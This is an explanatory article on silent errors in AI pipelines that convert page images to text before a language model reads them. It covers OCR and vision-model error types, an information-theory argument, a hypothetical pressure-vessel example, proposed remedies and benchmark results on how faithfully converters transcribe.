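# Lossy image-to-text conversion as an unmonitored failure point in AI pipelines

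## How a text version comes to replace the original page

In image-to-text conversion, a program turns a picture of a page, table, chart, drawing or schematic into text. Its oldest form is optical character recognition (OCR), which converts images of text into characters. *OCR in the Foundation Model Era*, a survey by Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), dates the first attempts to read print by machine to the 1910s. Today the text often goes straight to a second program, typically a large language model (a system trained on large amounts of text to produce more of it). This program answers questions, fills in forms or runs calculations, and in many systems it never receives the picture.

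The converter is the model or program that turns the image into text or structured data. Its output, which may be a paragraph, a table or a graph, is called the intermediate representation, and the downstream model works from it. A handoff is the point where one step's output becomes the next step's input. If the converter misreads a number, the downstream model receives a wrong number that looks just like the correct ones. A wrong output that looks normal and comes with no warning is called a silent error.

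### One page through the pipeline

In a hypothetical example, an engineer adds a scanned data sheet for a small pressure vessel to a company's document store, along with several thousand others. The sheet has a table of design conditions, some notes under it and a sketch of the shell. Months later, a colleague asks the system how thick the vessel's wall must be.

The page starts as an image, which a converter turns into text. Li and colleagues sort current converters into five families. Modular toolkits such as Tesseract chain separate programs for finding text, recognising it and tidying the result. Specialised document models are vision-language models (VLMs), language models that also take images as input, and they write out the whole page in one pass. Hybrid systems first divide the page into regions and then have a VLM read each one. General-purpose VLMs such as GPT-6 transcribe pages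 when prompted. Commercial services use any of these methods behind an interface, often without disclosing which. Many of these converters are document parsers, which convert whole pages into structured text, including tables and reading order. A converter's design affects how it fails. In a hybrid system, for example, if the first stage misses a region, the stage that assembles the page cannot restore it.

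The conversion produces an intermediate representation, usually in Markdown, HTML or JSON, which are text formats for marking headings, tables and fields. Even if every character is right, plain Markdown, HTML or LaTeX output generally omits the link between each element and its region of the image, as Li and colleagues point out. Anyone who doubts the row with the design pressure therefore has to search the original page for it.

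The converted text then goes into a document store. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a model answers from passages that the system fetches from this store. Software splits the text into chunks and computes an embedding for each, a list of numbers that puts passages of similar meaning close together. When a question arrives, the system finds the closest chunks and passes only those to the downstream model. *OCR Hinders RAG* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which introduced a benchmark to measure how conversion errors affect answers, used a chunk size of 1,024 and passed on the two best matches. For one of its file-search tools, OpenAI lists chunks of 800 tokens (words or pieces of words) with an overlap of 400, and at most 20 chunks per question. The model that answers the colleague may therefore not see the whole converted page. If a note below the table limits the design pressure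 to a certain temperature but falls in a different chunk, the model may get the pressure without the note.

The stage at which the image is dropped depends on the product, and the rules are easy to miss. In one documented pipeline for Microsoft's Azure AI Search, a language model writes a short description of each extracted image, and the system embeds and searches that description. A Microsoft tutorial shows that the cropped images are kept in a separate store, and an application can display them to its user. This helps users who look at the images, but it doesn't by itself pass them to the downstream model.

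ChatGPT reads both text and images in a PDF that a user attaches to a chat. For a file saved to a project or to a custom GPT's knowledge, embedded images "may not be included automatically", according to OpenAI's *Uploading files and audio to ChatGPT* as it stood in December 2026. OpenAI's earlier *File Uploads FAQ* stated that, except for Enterprise PDFs, ChatGPT would extract the digital text and "discard any images". According to OpenAI's *File inputs* documentation for developers, a vision-capable model receives a PDF as text plus page images, but a Word or PowerPoint file as text only. The sheet's file format can therefore determine whether the downstream model receives the sketch of the vessel.

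Amazon Web Services (AWS) has a similar problem in its Bedrock service. The default parser outputs only text, and AWS's *Parsing options for your data source* recommends other parsers for documents with figures, charts or tables. But if one of those parsers fails on a file, Bedrock uses the default parser instead, according to AWS's *ParsingConfiguration*. A customer who chose a parser that handles images can still end up with some files stored as text alone.

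### Why pipelines convert at all

Cost is one reason a text version replaces the original page. AWS's default parser is free, while the alternatives charge by the page or token. OpenAI warns that sending page images along with text can increase token use. If the model is given the image, each question also incurs the charge for it again, whereas the page is converted to text only once.

Search is probably the stronger reason. A description in words lets a text query find a diagram and, according to Microsoft, provides captions a model can cite verbatim. Embedding the image directly works well for finding pictures that look alike but gives the model no ready text to cite. Another reason is that some language models accept only text, though this matters less now that the leading models accept images. People can also read and correct a text record and compare two versions of it.

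The people who build these systems know that converting images to text loses information. Microsoft (2024) described a pipeline that turned every image into text ahead of time, and acknowledged that the descriptions depend entirely on the instructions in the prompt and "can't capture every detail".

### Four kinds of error

The simplest error is an omission, where something on the page never reaches the text. *How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* (2026), a benchmark study from May, shows the parser Logics-Parsing-v2 dropping the label "Social" and its 25% weight from a page of environmental, social and governance scores. The parser kept the neighbouring labels and all three scores, so the gap is hard to spot. Losing a single word can do more damage than losing a paragraph. *ParseBench-2* (2026), which grades parsing errors by severity, puts a dropped "not" in its most serious class.

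Rewriting replaces the printed text with something more likely. Changing a draughtsman's "flagne" to "flange" is harmless, but the same kind of change to a part number or surname can introduce an error. In one *ParseBench-2* example, Riverside becomes Riverview. VLMs combine visual information from the page with learned language patterns, and *When Low CER is Not Enough* (2026) argues that relying on those patterns may become a liability when the print is badly degraded. A misread digit also counts as rewriting, since the converter has replaced the printed digit with one it scored as more likely.

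Invention, which the literature calls hallucination, is output that corresponds to nothing in the source. Li and colleagues describe a case from olmOCR 2, a document model released in October 2025. A bug had kept blank pages out of the training data, and the model then produced text for blank pages. Fixing the bug and retraining left the benchmark scores unchanged, so the scores had never reflected the fault. Models also invent rows in tables.

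Misassociation occurs when a converter reads a value correctly but attaches it to the wrong label, row, part or connection. For example, if the vessel sheet lists a test pressure of 2.34 MPa just below the design pressure, the converter might put 2.34 in the design-pressure row. *CC-OCR V2* (2026) found persistent weaknesses of this kind in the multimodal models it tested in May 2026, along with errors in tables with merged cells.

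Finer divisions exist, and some cases fall between the four categories. *Reading or Guessing?* (2026) uses eight categories for transcriptions of Ancient Greek editions alone. *DOCR-Inspector* (2025) describes superscript footnote markers that are transcribed as ordinary characters in the main text. A pressure of 1.8 followed by footnote marker 2 could then become 1.82, which is the wrong number even though each character is correct.

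### Faithful and valid

Li and colleagues define OCR in terms of "faithful transcription". The output should reconstruct all the text, notation and structure visible in the image and include nothing that the image doesn't support. A faithful output therefore keeps the source's mistakes, such as a wrong total printed at the foot of a table.

An output is valid if it is well formed and a rule checker or solver accepts it, whether or not it matches the source. A record with a design pressure of 1.3 MPa passes any check that requires only a positive number and a unit of pressure, even if the sheet has 1.8. A netlist is a text list of a circuit's components and the nodes each one connects to. A simulator will run a netlist with two connections swapped, provided the result is still a complete circuit, but a faithful netlist may fail the check if the drawing has a dangling wire. A converter that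 "repairs" the wire to pass the check makes its output valid but less faithful, and hides a drafting error from the people who needed to know about it.

### Why later steps cannot restore a lost detail

Write X for the page, T for the text that the converter makes from it, and A for the downstream model's answer. If the downstream model sees only T, the three form a Markov chain, X → T → A: given T, the answer has no further dependence on the page. Mutual information, written I(X;T), measures how much knowing T reduces uncertainty about X. A standard result, the data-processing inequality, then gives

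I(X;A) ≤ I(X;T).

The proof is short. The information that T and A together carry about X splits in two ways:

I(X;T) + I(X;A|T) = I(X;A) + I(X;T|A).

Because A depends on X only through T, the term I(X;A|T) is zero. That leaves I(X;T) = I(X;A) + I(X;T|A), and the last term cannot be negative.

If a converter outputs "1.3" both for sheets with 1.3 printed on them and for otherwise identical sheets with 1.8, both kinds of sheet end up with the same text, and no downstream model, however capable, can use that text to tell them apart.

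Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, prove the matching result for error rates, that the best achievable error rate with the full source is at least as good as with only a message written from it. A reader with the full source could always write the message itself and then apply whatever rule the message's reader uses. The paper is about text messages between models, but the argument does not require the source to be text.

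Text made from an image can carry very little information. *Making Language the Low-Rate Code of Vision* (2026) puts the content of a thirty-word image caption at about a hundred nats (some 144 bits, or 18 bytes). The reader of a summary may not notice what is missing. *Facts Without Rules* (2026) examines handoffs in which a summary keeps a fact but drops the rule that restricts its use, so the next model cannot tell that a restriction ever applied. The same problem would arise if the text version of a data sheet left out a footnote restricting one of its values.

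One limit of the inequality is that a loss is harmless if the task does not need the lost detail. For example, reading the wall thickness does not require the colour of the title block. In the formal model of *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026), information lost at a handoff does no harm when the summary is sufficient, meaning that it keeps everything the task depends on. But a converter usually runs before the question is asked, so it keeps or drops details before anyone knows which ones will matter.

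In *CaptionQA*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured how much accuracy drops when questions are answered from a caption instead of the image. They had models caption 657 images, then had a text-only model, Qwen2.5 72B, answer 33,027 multiple-choice questions from the captions alone. In November 2025, accuracy was 9.2 to 16.4% lower with captions from even strong proprietary models than with the images. In the paper's illustration, an application that was 90% correct would fall to between 74% and 81%.

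A model may also guess correctly from general knowledge. *Divergence, Entropy, Information* (2017) states that the inequality holds "in the absence of additional information sources", and a language model's general knowledge is such a source. If the text drops the unit after a pressure, the model can often supply it. If another document in the store also gives the design pressure, the model can find it there, and the simple chain no longer describes the system. But a guess from general knowledge reflects what such pages usually contain, so it fails on an unusual page. To exclude questions that could be answered from general knowledge, Yang and colleagues put each question to a text-only model ten times without the image, shuffling the options, and discarded those it answered correctly too often.

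The last limit is the reader's ability. Mutual information counts everything that unlimited computation could extract, and real models extract much less. Encrypting a message preserves its information but makes it useless to anyone who cannot decrypt it. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) and *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (2021) both use this example to show that processing can create usable information even though it cannot create information. A good converter likewise creates usable information for a downstream model that reads images badly. Tran and Kiela concede the same point about a model that uses a long context poorly. The inequality therefore gives a reason to keep the original page, but it does not rule out converting it.

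### A vessel with the wrong wall

Back to the colleague's question, with invented numbers. The rule behind the calculation is that the wall must be thick enough to keep the maximum hoop stress, the stress running around the circumference, within the allowable stress, as ASME (1969), the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, puts it in a commentary on its pressure-vessel code. For a thin cylinder this gives

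t = PD/(2S),

where t is the wall thickness, P the design pressure, D the diameter and S the allowable stress. Real design codes add terms for weld quality and corrosion, which this sketch leaves out. Let D be 500 mm and S be 138 MPa, about the 20,000 psi that Engineers Edge's *Pressure Vessel Required Shell Thickness Chart* gives for the steel SA-516-70.

The sheet has a design pressure of 1.8 MPa, so the correct wall thickness is 1.8 × 500 / (2 × 138) = 3.26 mm. The converter reads the 8 as a 3, the downstream model receives 1.3 MPa, and the same formula gives 2.36 mm, which is 28% too thin. At the true design pressure, the hoop stress in that wall would be about 191 MPa, 38% over the allowable value.

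A reviewer who checks the calculation finds no error, because the formula, units and arithmetic are correct and a design pressure of 1.3 MPa is plausible for a vessel of this size. The answer may cite its source, but the citation will lead to a chunk of converted text that also gives 1.3. Lin, Ning and colleagues (2025) warn in *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* that errors at the perception step can propagate and accumulate through later steps, and here the next step might be an order for steel plate. The original figure of 1.8 MPa remains only in the scan and in any other documents that give the pressure.

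## Four proposed remedies and the case for each

Anyone who wants to stop the vessel's 1.8 from turning into 1.3 can improve the converter, remove it, check its output before the calculation starts, or go back to the file the picture came from. Each option has advocates, many of whom build products or standards around it.

### Improve the converter

A pipeline reuses each page's text, so a better converter improves every answer that depends on the document store without requiring changes to the rest of the system.

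This view suits companies that sell parsers, including LlamaIndex, which published *ParseBench-2*. In the benchmark's November 2026 ranking, the best document parser scored 90.1, against 85.7 for the best general vision model prompted to do the same job. The case looked weaker in 2024, when Zhang and colleagues found no OCR system good enough to build a high-quality document store for RAG.

Converters have since become small and versatile. Alibaba's *OvisOCR3 Technical Report* (October 2026) describes an openly available model with 0.8 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. At two bytes each, they take up about 1.6 GB. The model parses pages, reads charts, extracts fields, describes figures and rejoins tables split across pages. Five larger models, each specialised in one task type, helped to train it, but users need only the small one.

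OvisOCR3's prompt for plain transcription tells the model to preserve the text "without translation, paraphrasing, correction, or completion". When extracting fields, the model is supposed to return an empty string for a missing value instead of guessing. Its structured mode gives the coordinates of a box on the page for each region of text, so someone who doubts a value such as the design pressure can go straight to the right part of the scan. Another mode takes a box and returns only the text inside it, so software could reread a single table cell. The plain Markdown mode gives no boxes for text, so these benefits depend on which mode the customer picks.

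Prompts can ask for literal copying, but training can also reward it. Ordinary accuracy scores give little reason to copy a misprint. Suppose a page of 3,000 characters has five misspelt words, each one character away from the correct spelling. A converter that silently corrects all five still gets 99.8% of the characters right. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving OCR Faithfulness via Gated and Attenuated On-Policy Distillation*, trained models partly on pages with deliberate errors and scored each transcription of such a page by

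R = ηR_edit + (1 − η)R_recall.

R_edit measures how closely the whole transcription matches the true text, and R_recall is the share of altered words that the model copied exactly. η, a number between 0 and 1, sets the balance between them. On ordinary pages, only R_edit counts. The model transcribes each page several times, and training reinforces the attempts that score above the group's average. A "teacher" model, which has the correct transcription in its prompt, also supplies word-by-word guidance. This guidance becomes less reliable as the student model improves, so the method gradually reduces its weight.

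In September 2026, this training raised a small VLM's accuracy at copying altered words from 4% to 60% on one test. The model, Qwen3.5-2B, also scored higher on general parsing, so learning to copy literally did not make it worse at ordinary pages.

In *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*, Lee, Ak and colleagues at Amazon (2026) recommend traditional OCR, or a carefully chosen OCR-specialised VLM, for work that needs literal transcription, such as legal documents and forensics. They reason that traditional OCR recognises characters one at a time and has essentially no language model to override what is on the page. This helps with part numbers, which may not look like any word.

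### Let the downstream model see the page

The case for removing the converter is that doing so prevents conversion errors. If the downstream model reads the data sheet itself, no earlier program can have turned 1.8 into 1.3. The data-processing inequality supports this remedy, because text made from an image of a page cannot contain more information about the page than the image does.

The practical difficulty is search, because a store may hold thousands of pages and the system can't send them all to the model with every question. *ColPali* (2024), a paper partly supported by Illuin Technology, introduced a way to find pages without extracting their text. According to the paper, preparing the text is the main bottleneck in industrial document search, and improving the embedding model matters less. In a common simple set-up, the software keeps only the running text and discards figures,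 images and tables as noise.

ColPali indexes a picture of the page instead. It divides the picture into 1,024 patches, and a vision model turns each patch into a vector, a list of numbers. A language model then processes the vectors together, so that each also reflects what surrounds its patch, and a final layer reduces each vector to 128 numbers. A short text prompt included with every page adds six more vectors. At two bytes per number, each page takes 1,030 × 128 × 2 = 263,680 bytes, which matches the paper's figure of 257.5 KB. Ten thousand pages would need about 2.6 GB before compression.

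When a question arrives, ColPali computes one vector for each of its tokens. It compares each token's vector with every patch on a page, keeps the best match and adds up the results:

score(q, d) = Σᵢ maxⱼ (qᵢ · dⱼ).

Here qᵢ is the vector for the i-th token of the query, dⱼ is the j-th vector of the page, and their dot product qᵢ · dⱼ is larger when they match better. As an example with invented scores, suppose the query is "design pressure" and each word is one token. On the vessel's data sheet, the best match for "design" scores 0.9 and the best match for "pressure" scores 0.8, a total of 1.7. A page about tyre pressures might score 0.2 and 0.8, a total of 1.0, so the data sheet ranks higher.

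This method is called late interaction because the question and the page interact only in the final comparison. The system can compute the page vectors months in advance. In the paper's measurements, encoding a question took about 30 milliseconds, and the comparison added about one millisecond per thousand pages.

The researchers trained ColPali on 118,695 pairs, each made up of a question and the page that answers it. For each question, the training loss is log(1 + exp(s⁻ − s⁺)), where s⁺ is the score of the right page and s⁻ is the score of the best-scoring wrong page in the same batch. The loss shrinks as s⁺ increases relative to s⁻.

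The matches also show why the system retrieved a page, and a person can view them as a heatmap over the page. In one example, for a question about which hour of the day had the highest electricity generation, the token for "hour" matches the words "hourly" and "hours" on the page, and also the chart's horizontal axis, which represents hours.

ColPali only finds pages, though, and another model has to answer the question. If the system finds the data sheet with ColPali but passes the sheet's OCR text to that model, the digit can still change. The paper's longer-term aim is a system that would "purely function from image features", with a VLM reading the retrieved page. ColPali's vectors also lose detail, which may bring up the wrong page but can't alter a number on the page the VLM reads.

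Without a converter, the downstream model has to read the image itself. Alimin and Schweidtmann (2026), in *GraphRAG for Engineering Diagrams*, object that this hides the recognition steps. If an answer about a plant drawing is wrong, an engineer can't easily tell whether the model misread a symbol or reasoned badly from a correct reading. Alimin and Schweidtmann think this leaves little room for systematic improvement other than switching models.

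### Keep the text and check it at each handoff

A text log can preserve, in readable form, exactly what the downstream model received. If the vessel's wall turns out too thin, an investigator who finds 1.3 in the log and 1.8 on the scan knows that the image-to-text conversion failed.

Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, argue for checking before each handoff, which they call "propagation control, not detection". They studied a chain of four language-model agents that write financial reports. Each agent receives only the previous agent's text, without the source documents or any measure of confidence. A wrong cost figure leads to a wrong growth rate, which then becomes a confident sentence about the company's difficulties. By then a reviewer has no simple number to look up, so the best time to check a figure is before the next agent transforms it. In their experiment,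 checking at every handoff worked far better than checking once at the end, although the checks had reference figures to compare with.

Compilers, the programs that translate the code people write into code a machine can run, offer a precedent. A compiler's mistakes can also go unnoticed, because the original program looks correct and only the translation is wrong. One defence is to prove mathematically that the compiler translates every program correctly. This isn't feasible for a large optimising compiler, because it has too much code, the code changes too often, and the owner may not disclose it.

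In the late 1990s, computer scientists developed translation validation as an alternative to proving a compiler correct. After every run, a separate program called the validator tries to prove that the compiled code correctly implements the source.

To do this, the validator represents both programs in the same mathematical form. It also needs an automatic method of proof and an exact definition of a correct translation, usually that the new code does only what the source allows. Suppose the source contains 2 × x, and the compiler replaces this with an instruction that shifts the binary digits of x one place to the left. The validator doesn't need the reason for the change, only a proof that the two operations give the same result for every x. If the compiler shifts the digits two places by mistake, the proof fails and the validator rejects the translation.

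Pnueli, Shtrichman and Siegel (1998) described a fully automatic validator in *The Code Validation Tool (CVT)*. They noted that this approach avoids "freezing" the design of the code generator once someone has verified it. Converters would benefit in the same way, because vendors update them often and may run them as services whose workings customers can't see. Earlier test results may not hold after an update, but a check on every page continues to work.

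The compiler parallel is limited because source code has an exact meaning that a validator can compare the translation with, while a smudged 8 has no formal definition. A checker that compares the text with the scan has to read the scan itself and may make the same mistake as the converter. A checker that looks only at the text avoids this problem, but it can show only that the text is valid, not that it is faithful to the scan. The precedent therefore supports checks against the image more strongly than rules applied to the text alone. Converters that output box coordinates make checks against the image easier.

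### Start from the native design file

The fourth remedy is to use the original file instead of an image of it. Many engineering drawings begin as structured data. For example, an engineer draws a circuit in computer-aided design (CAD) software and exports it as a PDF. A converter that later processes the PDF may fail to recover information that the CAD file already contained.

Ma, Tian and colleagues (2026) make this case for electrical schematics in *Beyond Pixels*. They call it "structural blindness" when a model recognises the symbols in a schematic but misses how they connect, and they attribute it to pixel input, which discards the "explicit vector-defined relations" in the drawing file. Their system gives the model a graph of components and connections built from the CAD file.

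A CAD file may store a line as two endpoints and a symbol as a named block without recording that the line connects one symbol to another, so Ma and colleagues' software has to infer some connections. It generally treats two objects as connected if their endpoints lie within a set distance of each other, and a language model helps to interpret the result. The coordinates are exact, but a wire drawn slightly too short could still be missing from the graph.

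Plant-data exchange files also record the connections themselves. The main example is DEXPI (Data Exchange in the Process Industry), a standard for piping and instrumentation diagrams (P&IDs), the drawings that show a process plant's equipment, pipes and controls. According to the OPC Foundation's *DEXPI*, the chemical companies BASF, Bayer and Evonik launched the initiative in 2011 with software vendors such as Autodesk, Aveva and Siemens. They were concerned that plant owners often couldn't reuse a contractor's P&ID in different software, and that sometimes someone had to redraw it completely. They wanted the industry to move from a "document-centric" to a "data-centric" approach, which also suits language models.

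According to the *Information Model for P&I Diagrams based on DEXPI Standard* (Industrial Digital Twin Association, 2023), a DEXPI file can hold the piping topology (what connects to what), its graphical layout, the instrumentation structure and the tag names. Software that reads such a file can look up which valve a pump feeds instead of following a line across a crowded drawing.

A language model may still need the DEXPI file converted. DEXPI's XML, a text format for structured data, is meant for CAD software and is hard for engineers to inspect. Alimin and Schweidtmann, at Delft University of Technology, cite one simple P&ID page that took more than 150,000 tokens in this form. Their software turns the file into a knowledge graph, where a pump might be a node with its pressure attached and a link to the next valve. The graph is also an intermediate representation and could leave something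 out, but the program builds it from explicit data, so an engineer can test the mapping without judging how well a model reads pixels.

Native files can also cause errors. IDTA warns that the identifiers in DEXPI files can change over time and that two files may use the same identifier for different objects. Software that combines drawings by these identifiers could attach a valve's data to the wrong equipment, even with no image involved. IDTA's specification, written for DEXPI 1.3, adds a directory that links the local identifiers to stable ones.

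The larger obstacle is that the native file often isn't available. Alimin and Schweidtmann state that most industrial P&IDs still exist as PDFs or physical drawings. *From P&ID Drawings to Process Graphs* (Zhu, Duong and colleagues, 2026) describes archives built up over decades under differing drafting conventions, which take experts a lot of work to convert. Even when a contractor produces a drawing digitally, the plant's owner may receive it in a form that software can't interpret.

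The cheapest remedy for a recent drawing may be to ask the contractor for the original file. If an old drawing survives only as a scan, someone still has to read the picture. The OPC Foundation notes that a plant's operator has a legal duty to keep its P&IDs while the plant runs, so these old drawings can't be ignored.

### The facts in dispute

The choice between these remedies depends largely on how often converters misrepresent the image. If the best ones almost never change a clearly printed number, a company could buy one and leave the rest of its pipeline alone. It would still need a way to identify a good converter, and an accuracy score averaged over a whole page may not reveal the one wrong digit that makes the vessel's wall too thin.

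Frequent errors may also do little harm. A downstream model can ignore a garbled heading or find the correct pressure in another document, so the value of any remedy depends on how many conversion errors change an answer. The case for checking at handoffs also depends on later models and human reviewers usually missing these errors. If they reliably caught the errors in time, the extra checks would mostly add work.

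Removing the converter helps only if the downstream model reads the image at least as well as the converter does. *Lost in OCR Translation?* (Most, Winjum et al., 2025) found that a system based on ColPali did well on the kinds of documents it had been tuned on, while OCR-based systems did better on unfamiliar documents of varying quality. Anyone who keeps the converted text needs to know which errors each check can catch, and in particular whether any practical check would flag 1.3 MPa when the sheet has 1.8.

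## Do converters write what is on the page?

### A scanner that swapped digits

The best-known case of a machine silently changing numbers involved no language model. In *Xerox scanners/photocopiers randomly alter numbers in scanned documents*, the German technology researcher David Kriesel describes scanning a construction plan on a Xerox office machine in July 2013 and getting back a plan with different room sizes. The copy labelled one room as about 22 square metres and a much larger room next to it as 14. According to ITPro's *Xerox rushes to patch number swapping scanning flaw*, one figure had changed from 21.11 to 14.13. Kriesel had switched OCR off, so the machine only had to store a picture.

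The fault lay in how the machine compressed that picture. It saved scans in JBIG2, an image format for scanned text. Software that writes JBIG2 files usually cuts a page into small segments, groups the ones that look alike and stores one representative of each group. The file then shows that representative wherever a member of its group appeared on the page. If a 6 ends up in a group represented by an 8, the scan shows an 8 where the paper has a 6.

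This kind of compression can be lossless if the software also stores the difference between each segment and its representative, so that the 6 can be restored. Xerox's software apparently left that step out, and Kriesel blames this bug rather than JBIG2 itself.

The machine had copied the false digits from elsewhere on the page, so they were as sharp as the real ones. In a cost table, a 65 became an 85, with the dent that an 8 has on its left side. The error was noticed only because figures in such tables are usually in ascending order. On the construction plan, one machine made the same mistakes every time, while another made different ones on each of three runs.

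Xerox first pointed to notices in its manuals and recommended a higher quality setting. Kriesel reproduced the fault at that setting too, and on 12 August 2013 Xerox confirmed an eight-year-old bug that could affect every setting. Kriesel estimates that hundreds of thousands of machines were affected. A patch then removed the pattern matching, but it couldn't repair old scans. Without the paper original, nobody can prove which character a reused segment replaced. In March 2015, Germany's federal office for information security banned JBIG2 for archiving.

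This case is a problem for any remedy that relies on the scan, because a checker that compared the text with the page image would find a clear 85 in both.

Traditional OCR programs often make errors that are easier to spot. In *Can a Vision LLM Faithfully Transcribe Two Million Words?*, an undated comparison by the DAISY Consortium, which works on accessible publishing, the traditional program ABBYY FineReader turned "français" into "franpais". A reader or a spelling checker can catch that, because a wrong letter usually produces a non-word. A wrong digit is harder to catch because it just produces another number. Generative converters create the same problem with words, since they can replace one real word with another.

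### How expectation enters the transcription

A generative converter writes its output one token at a time. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability that depends on the image and on the text written so far. Bayes' rule splits that probability into two factors:

P(next | image, text so far) ∝ P(next | text so far) × P(image | next, text so far).

The first factor is expectation, or how likely the token would be if the converter could not see the page. The second is how well the image fits that token. The network doesn't compute the two separately, but the formula shows how they trade off.

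Suppose the page shows the misprint "prbolem", and treat the word as one token. To use invented numbers, the image might favour "prbolem" over "problem" by 1,000 to 1, while ordinary English favours "problem" by 100,000 to 1. The combined odds are 100 to 1 for "problem", so the converter corrects the misprint even though it had enough visual evidence to copy it. In a part number where the converter expects a B and an 8 equally, its choice depends only on the image. On a blank patch, the image fits every token equally badly, so the converter relies on expectation alone and may write a sentence that is not on the page.

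The vessel's design pressure is probably hard to guess from the surrounding words, much like the part number. Knowing English doesn't make 1.3 a much more likely reading than 1.8, although a model that has seen many similar data sheets may have learned which pressures are common.

### Misspelt words under test

Lee and colleagues measured the effect in July 2026 with FaithC4, a benchmark of 1,455 single-page documents: 500 in English, 500 in Chinese and 455 in Korean. They took passages from the web, altered about 5% of the characters and rendered the altered text as clean, dense pages in nine-point type. Because they made the changes themselves, they knew what a faithful transcription should contain.

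They altered words in three ways. Scrambling shuffles the letters inside a word, so that "standard" becomes "sdanartd". Visual substitution swaps letters for similar-looking ones ("stsndord"), and random substitution replaces the whole word with arbitrary letters ("xkpmewqi"). Chinese pages had no scrambled version, because Chinese doesn't put spaces between words.

The 15 systems were eight general-purpose VLMs, five OCR-specialised VLMs and two traditional OCR programs. The general-purpose models received a short request to extract all the text, with no warning about misspellings. The main measure was the increase in word error rate (WER), which is the number of word edits needed to turn the output into the true text, divided by the length of the true text. On English pages, the alterations raised WER by at most 0.72 percentage points for traditional OCR and by between 0.10 and 3.42 points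 for the specialised VLMs. The increase was between 0.59 and 3.44 points for most general-purpose VLMs, but reached 6.90 for InternVL3.5-4B. For Gemini-3-Flash it was at most 0.23 points, less than the largest increase for either traditional program.

Lee and colleagues also sorted the errors on altered words, counting an error as rewritten if the output matched the word's original spelling. For scrambled English words, the rewritten share ranged from 0% for Gemini-3-Flash, Tesseract and docTR to 58.63% for olmOCR-2-7B.

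The categories cover only the words that a system got wrong, so that last figure is a share of errors, although the paper's own text describes it as a share of all altered words. olmOCR misread 4.81% of the scrambled words and restored the original spelling in 58.63% of those, or about 2.8% of all scrambled words. The last column below applies the same multiplication to other systems, and its values are approximate.

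| System (English, scrambled words, July 2026) | Type | Rise in WER (points) | Scrambled words misread | Share of those errors that restored the original | Scrambled words restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesseract | Traditional | 0.17 | 0.69% | 0% | 0% |
| docTR | Traditional | 0.12 | 0.80% | 0% | 0% |
| MinerU2.5-Pro | Specialised VLM | 0.61 | 1.15% | 16.16% | 0.2% |
| LightOnOCR-2-1B | Specialised VLM | 1.40 | 1.96% | 53.69% | 1.1% |
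| olmOCR-2-7B | Specialised VLM | 3.42 | 4.81% | 58.63% | 2.8% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | General VLM | 0.13 | 0.60% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | General VLM | 1.94 | 3.37% | 23.99% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | General VLM | 2.29 | 3.00% | 27.35% | 0.8% |
| InternVL3.5-4B | General VLM | 6.90 | 10.40% | 46.37% | 4.8% |

Even the worst systems copied most of the misspellings. By this calculation, InternVL rewrote more words than olmOCR, although rewrites made up a smaller share of InternVL's errors.

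Scrambling caused more errors in the unaltered words than in the scrambled ones. An average English page had 599 words, about 44 of them scrambled. olmOCR got about two of those 44 wrong. Its error rate on the other 555 words rose from 0.42% on the clean version of the pages to 3.76%, or from about two words per page to about 21. Among general-purpose VLMs, Qwen3-VL-4B had the largest rise, to 7.3 times its clean rate, while Gemini-3-Flash rose to 1.2 times. Lee and colleagues suspect that rewriting and these extra errors have a common cause, because systems that rewrote more also tended to make more of the extra errors. But they classified only the errors on altered words, so we don't know whether the other words were rewritten, skipped or garbled.

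Performance on clean pages did not predict this. Gemini-3-Flash and Qwen3.5-4B each misread 0.35% of words on clean English pages. When nearby words were scrambled, Qwen3.5-4B misread 2.18% of the untouched words and Gemini-3-Flash misread 0.41%.

According to the paper, stronger language expectations explain why general-purpose VLMs did worst, then specialised VLMs, then traditional OCR. The results fit that order only loosely. The study didn't measure the strength of each system's expectations, and Gemini-3-Flash, a general language model, did about as well as the programs without a language model. In Chinese, Qwen3-VL-4B made slightly fewer errors on altered pages than on clean ones. In Korean, Tesseract got 40.10% of words wrong even on unaltered pages, so its small losses on altered ones don't show that it reads Korean well. A buyer is better off testing a particular converter than relying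 on its category.

### Short words, long words and codes

The same study's result on word length is much narrower than the paper's abstract suggests. It comes from a different task and only one model, Qwen3-VL-4B. Lee and colleagues highlighted a single word on each of 500 English pages and asked the model to read it. When they scrambled the word, the model restored the original spelling for 7.6% to 10.0% of words with four to six letters, 3.2% of those with seven and none with eight or more. Unlike the 58.63%, these percentages are shares of all the words tested. Only 138 words had eight or more letters, too few to rule out a rate of 1% or 2%.

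Inside the model, a scrambled word received more attention than the normal version, so the model had not overlooked the change. Of the 20 scrambled words that the model restored, 19 were in the quarter of cases where its internal representation, the list of numbers that encodes what it has read, was closest to that of the correct word. The model never restored a word made of random letters, presumably because the representation of such a word is not close to that of any real word. Sometimes it gave another prominent word from the page instead, such as "innovation" where the highlighted word had been "Leonardo".

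FaithC4 did not alter numbers. Its software changed only words of four or more characters, all of them letters or Chinese or Korean characters, so the benchmark has no error rate for a design pressure or a valve tag.

The study's nearest evidence comes from 150 real product-compliance documents containing Amazon product codes, which are ten-character strings such as B0CNSR37BD. Each converter transcribed the pages, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 then extracted the codes from the text. The F1 score falls when codes are missed or wrong. MinerU2.5-Pro scored 99.11%, docTR 96.08%, olmOCR 93.48%, Tesseract 86.39% and PaddleOCR-VL-1.5 74.48%. olmOCR beat Tesseract even though it often corrected misspelt words and Tesseract never did. A code has no familiar spelling to restore, so success depends more on how accurately the converter recognises the characters.

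### A page of random letters

A harder test is to make every word on the page unpredictable. In January 2026, Liang, Ying and colleagues did this in *Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?* to test DeepSeek-OCR, a model that compresses a page image into a small number of vision tokens, the units its language component reads. They replaced every word on 112 English pages with two to ten random letters in mixed case.

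In the model's Tiny mode, which compresses the page most, precision fell from 88.0% on ordinary text to 19.8%. This is the drop from about 90% to 20% in the paper's abstract. Precision fell less with less compression, from 95.2% to 42.1% in Small mode and from 97.9% to 61.7% in Base mode. PaddleOCR-v5, a traditional pipeline, still scored 89.5%, about five points below its result on ordinary text, so the letters were readable.

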